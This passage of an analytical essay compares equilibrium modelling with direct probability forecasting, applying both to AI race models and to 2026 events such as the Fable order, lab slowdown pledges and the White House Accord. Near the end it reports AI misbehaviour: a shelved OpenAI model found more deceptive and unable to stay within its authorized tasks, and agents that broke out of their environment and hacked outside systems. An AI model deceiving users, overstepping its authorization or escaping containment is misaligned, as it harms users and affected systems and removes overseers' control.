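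European Union legislation provides a harder test because researchers can give many models the same information. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König assembled experts' estimates of what each member state, the Commission and the Parliament wanted on disputed points in 66 legislative proposals. Contributors used these estimates to predict the outcomes with a range of bargaining and voting models. Averages of the parties' positions were very hard to improve on, and they predicted outcomes more accurately than models that represented the formal rules of procedure in detail.

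An invented example shows how much the choice of model can matter. Three blocs negotiating over fishing quotas want cuts of 0%, 50% and 100%, and their weights, which combine influence and interest, are 55, 20 and 25. If a bloc with a majority of the weight can impose its will, the forecast is 0%. The weighted average is 35%, and the simple average is 50%. An average will do well if ministers expect to deal with each other for years and prefer not to humiliate anyone. It is also less sensitive to mistakes. If the experts had overstated the first bloc's weight by 10 points and the true weights were 45, 30 and 25, the weighted average would rise only to 40%, while the forecast from majority power would rise to 50%, the position of the bloc in the middle.

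Averages have not been the most accurate method in every comparison. In a 2011 article, *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, Bueno de Mesquita introduced a model that solves for an equilibrium in which players are uncertain about each other, and tested it on the European data. It outperformed the competing models in most of his tests, and did relatively better where the politics were more coercive. This is evidence that equilibrium reasoning can improve forecasts that already use good information about what the players want, at least where they can force each other to give way. However, the model's inventor ran these tests himself, and they covered settlements that had already happened.

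These tests compare equilibrium models with averages and with each other, but not with direct judgment, because the experts who supplied the positions did not give probabilities for the final result. A bargaining model might beat an average and still do worse than the experts whose estimates it uses. Such a model also predicts where a group will settle, which is a different task from predicting whether one member will hold out.

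### Geopolitical tournaments

Direct probabilities had a poor record before researchers began running tournaments. Green and Armstrong cite work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which 20 experts predicted the outcomes of foreign-policy conflicts no better than chance. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year tournament in which university teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to world events. Typical questions were whether a leader would lose office or whether two countries would sign an agreement by a given date. Forecasters could revise their probabilities as news came in, and the organizers scored the forecasts by squared error.

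The most successful team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. In a 2014 paper on the first two years, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and her colleagues found that training in probability, working in teams, and putting the top 2% of forecasters together all improved accuracy. The training taught people to look for comparable past cases and to average several estimates. Teamwork helped here, although collaboration had not helped Green and Armstrong's experts. One likely reason is that the tournament's teams worked together for months and could see how their forecasts had turned out.

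This is good evidence that people can learn to give useful probabilities for political events, including some that depend on a rival's decision. It does not show that they should ignore equilibrium reasoning, because forecasters could use any method they liked and the project's later training materials included advice to consider the powerful players and their preferences. The questions covered events as different as elections, oil prices and troop withdrawals, and only some depended on one actor anticipating another. A forecaster's average score therefore does not show how well that person predicts strategic choices.

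Bueno de Mesquita and Tetlock exchanged views on the rival approaches online as the tournament was starting. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner discussed the suggestion that hybrid methods like Bueno de Mesquita's would forecast best in a noisy, interdependent world. They considered the commentators' arguments reasonable and testable, and thought that people on all sides could agree on a fair test.

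### What a fair test would need

None of this evidence directly compares subjective probabilities with equilibrium reasoning. Green's game theorists forecast the same conflicts as the other forecasters but probably didn't solve any games. The bargaining models used the same information as the averages but weren't compared with direct probability estimates. The tournaments scored probabilities properly, but their main experiments varied training and teamwork and let forecasters choose how to reason.

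A better design would ask people for the probability of each decision before anyone knows the outcome, then ask the same people what each party wants and believes. The researchers would use those answers to build and solve a game, then score both forecasts once the outcome is known. Using the same people for both forecasts would help separate the effect of the method from differences in what people know. Gomez and colleagues came close to this design with three events, but they modeled one person's choice each time and did not look for an equilibrium.

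If one method were truly better in 60% of conflicts, a study that simply counted wins would need about 200 conflicts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how to handle games with several equilibria. Letting forecasters assign probabilities to the equilibria would make the equilibrium forecast partly a direct judgment, while using a fixed rule such as risk dominance to pick one would make the study partly a test of that rule.

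## What equilibrium models of AI competition predict

Researchers worked out the equilibria of an AI race more than a decade before AI companies publicly discussed slowing down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the Armstrong who studied role-playing.) Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

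A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster in equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
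| --- | --- |
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities gains too little from cutting safety to justify the added risk. When both teams' capabilities are public, a close race is very dangerous. A leader that is only 0.2 ahead sets its safety level at 0.2, because at any higher level the other team could overtake it by cutting its own precautions almost to nothing. The leader's AI then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

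Knowing rivals' capabilities can lower the risk of disaster as well as raise it. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both teams' capabilities are public. A forecaster who hears that labs will reveal more about their progress therefore has to judge how hostile the labs are to each other, and how much a lab gains by cutting corners, before predicting even whether the risk will rise or fall.

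### Two cutoffs for the risk of disaster

The teams in that model set their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change their speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and in institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot strike while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, disaster strikes at a rate called the hazard and ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α greater than β.

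Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If they pace along the threshold at speed *g*, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) with no risk. If they race, their profits grow at the full rate α − β, but they face the hazard. With a constant hazard λ, and a rate *r* at which the firms discount future profits,

- joint pacing is worth 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)];
- joint racing is worth 1/[*r* − (α − β) + λ].

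Pacing gives firms at least as high a payoff as racing when λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is the growth they give up by pacing. If *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1 per year, this cutoff is 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year. Nobody has measured these quantities for real labs, so the numbers are only illustrative.

When the hazard is below the cutoff, joint pacing is not an equilibrium. A slower rival makes racing more profitable, so a firm that races always gets at least the joint-racing payoff, which in this region exceeds the joint-pacing payoff. At or above the cutoff, joint pacing is an equilibrium, but so is joint racing until the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. If α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the higher cutoff is 0.15, and the two cutoffs divide the hazard range into three regions.

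| Hazard per year | Racing an equilibrium? | Pacing an equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.05 | Yes | No |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.15 | No | Yes |

In these equilibria, each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, and it must be a best response from every possible starting point. When the hazard rises as capabilities move further above the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and the same cutoffs apply.

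Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 0.02 and 0.06, so a hazard of 0.10 moves from the middle region to the top one. A forecaster who becomes more optimistic about safety research should therefore think pacing more likely, even if the hazard above the threshold stays the same.

### Why racing survives when both firms prefer pacing

Suppose the hazard is 0.10 and *r* is 0.2. Joint pacing is then worth 6.7 and joint racing 5. The table shows each firm's payoff if both had to choose one speed and keep it forever, with the row firm's payoff first.

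| | Rival paces | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm paces** | 6.7, 6.7 | 2.9, 10 |
| **Firm races** | 10, 2.9 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A firm that paces alone does not reduce the risk, because the risk depends on the more advanced firm, which is still racing.

Pacing becomes an equilibrium because the firms can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that falls behind races to catch up, so a firm that breaks away immediately faces a racing rival and gets a payoff of 5 instead of 10. But pacing earns nothing against a rival that always races, so two firms that each expect the other to race will both race.

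A firm in the lead has slightly more reason to try slowing down, since it can reduce the hazard until its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh work through such a case, also in the middle region but with different numbers. If a leader on the safety threshold paces until its rival draws level and then races, its payoff is 0.3396 times its initial rate of profit. Racing at once yields slightly more, 0.3448 times that rate, because the short safe period does not quite make up for the lost lead.

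The same comparison explains the upper cutoff. When both firms slow down, each loses growth from its own capability but recovers part of that loss because its rival also advances more slowly. A leader that slows down alone recovers nothing, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher, above (1 − *g*)α. Above this cutoff, always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Firms may still race when the hazard is in the top region, because the theorem rules out only the strategy of racing in all circumstances. Even under the pacing strategy, firms race if they are already too far above the safety threshold. With a hazard of 0.20, two equally advanced firms should keep racing if they are more than about two years of full-speed development above it, because waiting for safety to catch up would take over four years, during which the danger would continue and profits would not grow. A forecast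 for real labs therefore depends on how far ahead of safety they already are, as well as on the hazard.

### What each firm can see

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that deploy each new model after a fixed lag. Until it is deployed, the new model is hidden from the rival and brings neither profit nor risk. This lets a firm race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot take away.

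At a hazard of 0.10, this temptation eliminates the pacing equilibrium if the lag exceeds about four years. At 0.06, just above the lower cutoff, a lag of eight months is enough. Above the upper cutoff, joint pacing can be an equilibrium however long the lag is. But in this version joint racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, because Fudenberg and Koh require only that each firm's plan be a best response at the start. So if labs can hide their progress, a forecaster should be less confident that a high hazard rules out racing.

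Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the lag. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, which might seem to count against this, teams can't change course after choosing a safety level, so a team that learns a rival's capability finds out only how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival break away can respond, and the prospect of that response deters the rival. Transparency is therefore more likely to help if labs can still change their plans when the information arrives.

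### Doubts about the rival's rationality

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know that they are both rational. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh drop this assumption. Each firm is rational with probability *p*, and otherwise never stops. A firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay.

They illustrate this with a hazard so extreme that a racing pair would last one unit of time on average. If news of a stop takes two units on average to arrive, their formulas give the following results.

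| Probability that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do in equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below 9% | Race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Usually stop, if *p* is well above 17% |

When *p* is below 9%, a firm won't stop, because its rival is too unlikely to respond. In the middle range, a firm will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first. Above that range, stopping first is worthwhile. When *p* is 50%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4% in any equilibrium. The thresholds are low because racing is nearly suicidal in this example, so even a small chance of a response makes stopping attractive.

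That 4% assumes that both firms are rational, so it is not the overall chance of disaster. An observer who gives each firm an independent 50% chance of being rational gives only a 25% chance that both are. An irrational firm never stops, and one such firm is enough to cause the disaster, so the probability of disaster is at least 75%. If *p*, the chance that each firm is rational, is 90%, the probability of disaster is at least 19%. The equilibrium calculation covers almost everything about how rational firms would treat each other, but most of the remaining risk depends on *p*, which the forecaster has to judge directly.

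In this model, a modest improvement in monitoring could also leave two suspicious firms worse off. Suppose *p* is 8%. If a firm takes three units of time on average to learn that the other has stopped, it is an equilibrium for rational firms to stop at once. With an average delay of one unit, it isn't, because each firm would rather keep racing until it hears that the other has stopped. With a delay of half a unit, the other firm finds out soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

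### When the players are states

Supporters of racing often argue that if one country doesn't build advanced AI, its rival will. Philosophers and political analysts dispute the game-theoretic model behind this argument. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) both reject the argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the situation a trust dilemma. They argue that states that prioritize survival would prefer joint restraint, because a race raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI.

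If the race is a trust dilemma, a forecaster has to know what each state expects the other to do. But even agreement on the kind of game would not provide a probability. *Against racing to AGI* warns against reading much into the numbers in such payoff tables beyond their order, but order alone barely constrains how much trust a player needs. In the two-lab game, where a lab gets 3 for racing alone and 2 if both race, it should pace if it gives its rival more than a 67% chance of pacing. Without changing the order of the payoffs, raising the 3 to 3.9 increases the required chance to 95%, while lowering the 2 to 0.1 instead reduces it to 9%.

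*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. Their choices depend mainly on how bad they think losing control would be and how far ahead one of them is. If they think it would be bad enough, both pause. If they are less worried, they race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, joint pausing and joint racing can both be equilibria. In some cases, the leading state pauses and the other races to overtake it. A forecaster who considers only joint racing and joint pausing would miss this possibility.

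Roussel and colleagues say that their framework identifies stable outcomes without predicting what the other player will do. They think there is currently little room for a joint pause, but that growing concern about AI is creating more. Two studies from the research organization RAND also link greater risk to cooperation. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first, according to a summary in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding cumulative existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

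Tan himself reaches the opposite conclusion, that a worse catastrophe does not restrain the race. Suppose a state is sure that its rival will deploy a powerful AI if it does not do so first. Whichever AI is deployed has a 0.3 probability of causing a disaster in which each state loses 100. If there is no disaster, the state that deployed the AI gains 10 and the other gets nothing. Deploying first is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23 and waiting is worth −30, so the state should deploy even though it expects a bad result. If each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead, deploying would still be better by 7, because the risk of disaster is the same either way.

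The states would both prefer that nobody deployed, but Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will keep accelerating. Roussel and colleagues allow one state's pause to be part of an equilibrium in which the other pauses too. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the rival's decision is still open. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms in a large enough market race even when reaching AGI has negative expected value. (The first author is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not the Bruce who built the bargaining models.)

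A serious accident that did not destroy civilization would provide some evidence about who is right. Tan predicts that such a "warning shot" would not slow the race, because the winner's prize would be unchanged. In Roussel and colleagues' model, an accident that made both states more afraid of losing control would make a joint pause easier to sustain.

### Assumptions that look like predictions

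Some models give a single precise forecast because their builders specify the actors' behavior in advance. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers three labs moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits research by all three, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

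The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of competition so that racing labs would choose the speed he had assumed. The model therefore can't be evidence that labs will race that fast, or that they will race at all.

The real predictions of Gan's model are about what would change the labs' speed. If one lab adopted the slower pace, the others would slow down only part of the way. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about building more capable AI, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan also predicts that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. These predictions depend on the payoffs Gan assumed, but unlike the 18 months, they don't simply restate numbers Gan put in.

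### From three regions to a probability

A forecaster can turn Fudenberg and Koh's three regions into a forecast by judging how likely each one is. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the forecaster gives a 30% chance to the low region, where only racing is an equilibrium, 50% to the intermediate region, where both racing and pacing are, and 20% to the high region, where only pacing is. The forecaster also assumes that the labs are close enough to the safety threshold to pace. The probability of pacing is then

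0.2 + 0.5*q*,

where *q* is the probability that labs in the intermediate region play the pacing equilibrium. It lies anywhere from 20% to 70% until the forecaster judges *q*. Someone who thinks the two equilibria are equally likely should say 45%. Equilibrium reasoning has reduced the possible range from 100 percentage points to 50, but the rest has to come from direct judgment.

Payoff dominance would make *q* equal to 1 throughout the interior of the intermediate region, since both firms do better there by pacing. But a lab also has to consider what happens if it paces and its rival races, which depends on how soon it would find out. Suppose each lab can either race or pace until it sees the other race. With the earlier numbers and a hazard of 0.10, the table shows the minimum probability a lab must assign to its rival choosing the pacing option before it should choose that option too.

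| Lag before a lab sees its rival's progress | Required probability that the rival paces |
| --- | --- |
| None | Any above 0% |
| 1 year | 35% |
| 2 years | 59% |
| 3 years | 79% |

If rivals can see each other's choices immediately, a lab loses almost nothing by trying to pace, because it can start racing as soon as its rival does. Two labs that each give the other an even chance of pacing should pace if the lag in seeing each other's choices is one year and race if it is two. A forecaster therefore has reason to set *q* higher when outside evaluators have good access to the labs. But a short lag doesn't guarantee pacing, since a lab might still race with a one-year lag if it thinks its rival has a 20% chance of pacing.

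The forecaster should also check whose beliefs about the hazard the 30%, 50% and 20% describe, because labs act on their own beliefs and may disagree. A lab that puts the hazard below 0.05 will race whatever its rival thinks. Suppose the forecaster gives each lab a 70% chance of believing that the hazard is at least 0.05. If the labs' beliefs are independent, there is a 49% chance that both believe this, so the forecast probability that neither lab races can't be higher than 49%. If the labs read the same test results and draw the same conclusions, the limit is 70%.

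The forecast would be lower still if the labs may already be so far above the safety threshold that they would race regardless. If there is a 25% chance of this, independent of the hazard, the original range of 20% to 70% becomes 15% to about 53%.

The list of equilibria may also be incomplete. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms can respond to everything that has happened so far, there are sometimes equilibria in which the two firms take turns at risky development and both do better than they would under pacing. A forecaster who considers only racing and pacing would miss this possibility.

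Real labs may also not respond to risk as the model requires. Volunteers in the laboratory AI race were no more cautious at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. A forecaster could therefore give 25% weight to the possibility that labs pace half the time whatever the hazard. The range of 20% to 70% then narrows to 28% to 65%, because part of the forecast now rests on a rough direct estimate that doesn't require choosing an equilibrium.

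Some decisions don't require a narrower range. Even at the top of the original range, the chance that the labs will not pace is 30%. If an unforeseen race would harm a government ten times as much as needless preparation, that chance is high enough for it to prepare before anyone settles *q*. But an investor who will build a data center only if racing is more likely than pacing needs to know whether *q* is above 60%, because the decision changes at that point.

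## What labs and governments did, and who foresaw it

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, an AI model the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it took the model offline for everyone. Forecasters published probabilities for when it would return and on what terms, and the outcome is known, so their forecasts can be scored. For most of the year's other decisions by labs and governments, people made predictions in words, without probabilities.

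Only a forecast made before the event can test a method, because someone explaining the event afterwards can choose payoffs to fit it. In the two-lab game, an analyst who has seen the labs race can set the payoff from racing alone at 5, and one who has seen them pace can set it at 3. Both models fit what happened, but neither analyst risked being wrong. Direct forecasters can also fit their forecasts to the outcome, by misremembering that they were 80% sure of it all along.

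### Forecasts with a date and a number

FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) has the fullest set of dated probabilities. FutureSearch builds AI forecasting systems, and it used one to forecast the end of the dispute, then graded the result. The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket took bets on the same question. An older play-money market, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, used a question from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The table gives the squared error for some of these forecasts, where lower is better.

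| Event | Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lab announces a pause on large training runs before 2026 | Play-money market, May 2025 | 12% | No | 0.01 |
| Fable returns for US users by July 1 | Polymarket, June 18 (its peak) | 73% | Yes | 0.07 |
| The same | Polymarket, June 23 | 34% | Yes | 0.44 |
| The same | FutureSearch, June 23 | 29% | Yes | 0.50 |
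| Fable returns for foreign customers by July 1 | FutureSearch, June 23 | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |

Polymarket's price moved away from the eventual outcome as the date approached, because President Trump had praised Anthropic on June 19 and then nothing happened for days. The later price may still have been reasonable, since events with a 34% chance happen about a third of the time. The last four rows all concern a single government order, so they amount to one test.

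FutureSearch's method resembles adversarial risk analysis, with the government's unknown motive in place of a rival's unknown payoffs. The author gave a 52% chance that the order was political leverage, 30% that officials feared foreign access to the models, 10% that they had made a sincere mistake and 8% that the model itself was dangerous. The system forecast each outcome separately under each motive, and the author averaged the results. For a negotiated compromise, this gives

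0.52 × 49% + 0.30 × 54% + 0.10 × 45% + 0.08 × 49% ≈ 50%.

The motive hardly affected that forecast, since the four conditional probabilities are close together. It had a much larger effect on the forecast of whether Fable would come back weakened. FutureSearch put that chance at 58% if the model was dangerous and between 14% and 22% otherwise.

Breaking the question down by motive did not improve the forecast of Fable's return, which came on July 1. The calculation by motive gave a median of July 10, and a single direct judgment gave July 2. The author trusted the calculation more and settled on July 9.

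The worst miss was FutureSearch's forecast that foreign customers would wait months longer than Americans. It reasoned sensibly from incentives that, because the order targeted foreigners, lifting it for them would be the government's real concession. The argument held under all four motives, which the author took as a check on the forecast, but this agreement added little because all four forecasts assumed that officials would lift the restriction in stages. Instead, Anthropic shipped a new safety classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department lifted the whole order.

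FutureSearch counts the result as the compromise it had predicted. That is a little generous, because foreign access was still limited in the compromise it described. A stricter judge might have counted the result as a quick restoration with few concessions, which FutureSearch had given a 27% chance.

Expert panels made forecasts over longer periods. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, two days before the Fable order. The order did not count because Fable was already public, so the question remained open. Some of the panel's forecasters had argued that governments usually regulate how companies deploy and use a model rather than its first release, which is what happened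 here.

Published scenarios are harder to score than either. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, has one ending in which the leading lab races and another in which it slows down. Some of the people behind it updated their forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Because the forecast assumes this, it doesn't predict whether the labs will choose to slow down.

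### Words, promises and costly restraint

In September 2026 several labs announced that they favored restraint. This should have changed a forecast only to the extent that a lab that will pace does such things more often than a lab that will race. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% chance that a lab will pace, assigns the invented rates below, and treats each act as separate evidence.

| What the lab does | Rate if it will pace | Rate if it will race | Chance that it will pace, afterwards |
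| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorses a slowdown | 95% | 80% | 44% |
| Promises access to outside evaluators | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Withholds a finished model | 30% | 5% | 88% |

A lab gives up almost nothing by endorsing a slowdown, so nearly any lab might do it. Letting evaluators in requires some sacrifice, but a lab can do it and keep developing at full speed. A lab that withholds a finished model gives up revenue and lets rivals catch up, but this is strong evidence only if a racing lab would rarely do it. If fear of lawsuits would lead a racing lab to withhold a faulty model 20% of the time instead of 5%, the last figure falls from 88% to 64%.

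### The call to pace the frontier

Amodei published his call on the morning of September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the replies in order. Elon Musk, who runs the lab xAI as part of SpaceX and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct at 7 p.m. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

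There had been signs of something like this. In June, Anthropic called for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), posted on September 6, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace". Pachocki was right about the mood, but nobody can score his remark as a forecast because it gives no number or deadline, doesn't define a slowdown, and mixes a prediction with a wish from someone who could help bring it about.

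Someone forecasting the replies directly needed a joint probability, because Musk, Altman and Hassabis were reacting to the same essay and could read each other's posts. After one rival had agreed in public, it was easier for the next to agree and more awkward to refuse. Giving each an independent 50% chance of endorsing the call ignores this dependence and implies a 12.5% chance that all three would.

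Axios had published the equilibrium argument six weeks earlier, on July 30. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that AI might soon need to slow down but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". Amodei's plan mostly fits this argument, since it limited speed only in steps that required companies and governments to coordinate. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised on the same day to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators.

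The three endorsements could have been sincere, but they could just as easily have come from the incentive, as in the two-lab game, to promise restraint regardless of one's plans. That incentive does not explain why Zuckerberg, who also had it, refused.

Both kinds of forecast leave out several important facts unless someone adds them. The US midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. The executives may have been choosing between limits they had helped write and limits written without them. Competitors who agree to restrict development may also break antitrust law, so Amodei wanted a government waiver for his second step. The lack of a signed agreement between the labs is therefore weak evidence that they preferred to race.

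Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when it called for a slowdown. A leading company has more to gain than its rivals if everybody slows down together. Altman said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026. A company gives up more by delaying a share sale than by posting agreement, although companies have other reasons to wait.

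Lifland and colleagues report that by November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. That speed could still be consistent with the promise, because Altman had defined pacing as progress that is "slower than it otherwise could be". A lab moving at twice its old speed meets that definition if it could have moved at two and a half times. Nobody can observe how fast a lab could have moved, so forecasters need a different question, such as whether METR's estimate for Anthropic will be below 1.5 in September 2027.

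David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, proposed a blunter test by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their appeals were an attempt to capture the regulators or an election-season trick. The test is unfair to a lab that would slow down if its rivals did but would lose too much by doing so alone.

### The White House Accord

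On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole process. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

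In June, FutureSearch put a 27% chance on a binding federal licensing or testing regime for frontier models by the end of 2026. The accord did not create one, and none existed in early December. If that is still so on December 31, the forecast will score 0.07. FutureSearch's stated reasons have held up well so far, since it cited an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. To predict the accord, a direct forecaster would have needed to ask about the chance of a *voluntary* agreement instead. The obvious precedent was July 2023, when seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House under President Biden. An administration that disliked regulation and faced public alarm had good reason to seek similar commitments.

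Equilibrium reasoning explains the accord's content well. An agreement without penalties has to be one that each party would keep anyway or could break with little consequence, so one would expect the accord to omit limits on speed, as it did. The same reasoning explains how Zuckerberg could sign it two weeks after opposing a coordinated slowdown, and why Nvidia, which sells chips to the others, had nothing to fear from it. But it would also have been consistent with no accord, or with one that had twenty signatories.

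The accord's timing and form owed a lot to Trump's tastes. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, and he told reporters that the accord was morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that he compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei, a frequent target of Trump's supporters, signed but called the accord only "a start". Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. A forecaster can learn more from these comments than from the signatures, because the two men's later behavior should differ in line with their views of the accord.

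The accord could still affect the race if the outside auditors get real access. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when rivals find out quickly that a lab has sped up. But under the accord, auditors are to check a company's controls, and a lab can have excellent controls while developing as fast as it can. Amodei's embedded evaluators, with offices, badges and company laptops, would be better able to notice a lab speeding up.

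### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it dropped the plan, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 28, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

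Of the four episodes, this is the clearest case of a lab restraining itself despite the competitive disadvantage, and the July argument about the prisoner's dilemma did not predict it. OpenAI held back alone, with no agreement in force and no sign that Anthropic or Google would wait. It had already paused parts of its frontier development once, after its agents broke out of their intended environment during the summer and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

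A defender of equilibrium reasoning can reply that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong game. If a model deceives its users and acts outside its instructions, releasing it may lose the company customers and bring lawsuits whatever its rivals do. Withholding it is then the best choice, with no need to forecast anyone else's behavior. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't count as a prediction because its payoffs were chosen after the event.

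Outsiders didn't have the most useful fact, the test result. Suppose that in August a forecaster gave a new model a 25% chance of failing its alignment tests, and thought OpenAI would withhold a failed model 60% of the time. The forecast for a withheld release is 0.25 × 0.6 = 15%. An employee who had the same view of the company but had seen the model fail should have said 60%. Brown and Cox's attacker creates the same problem for a defender, because the attacker also acts on what it learns after the defender makes the forecast.

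Earlier cases could have informed the 60%. Anthropic had withheld its more powerful Mythos model from general release because of the cyber risk, and the headline of AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reported that OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6. By the autumn, labs had held models back several times. In May 2025, traders had put the chance of a pause in large training runs at 12%, but that was a poor guide to whether labs would hold back a model, which is a much smaller step.

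OpenAI was under unusually strong pressure that week. The day after the Reuters story, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the executives knew such a story was coming, they would have found it harder to release a model that had just failed its tests, but whether they knew is not public.

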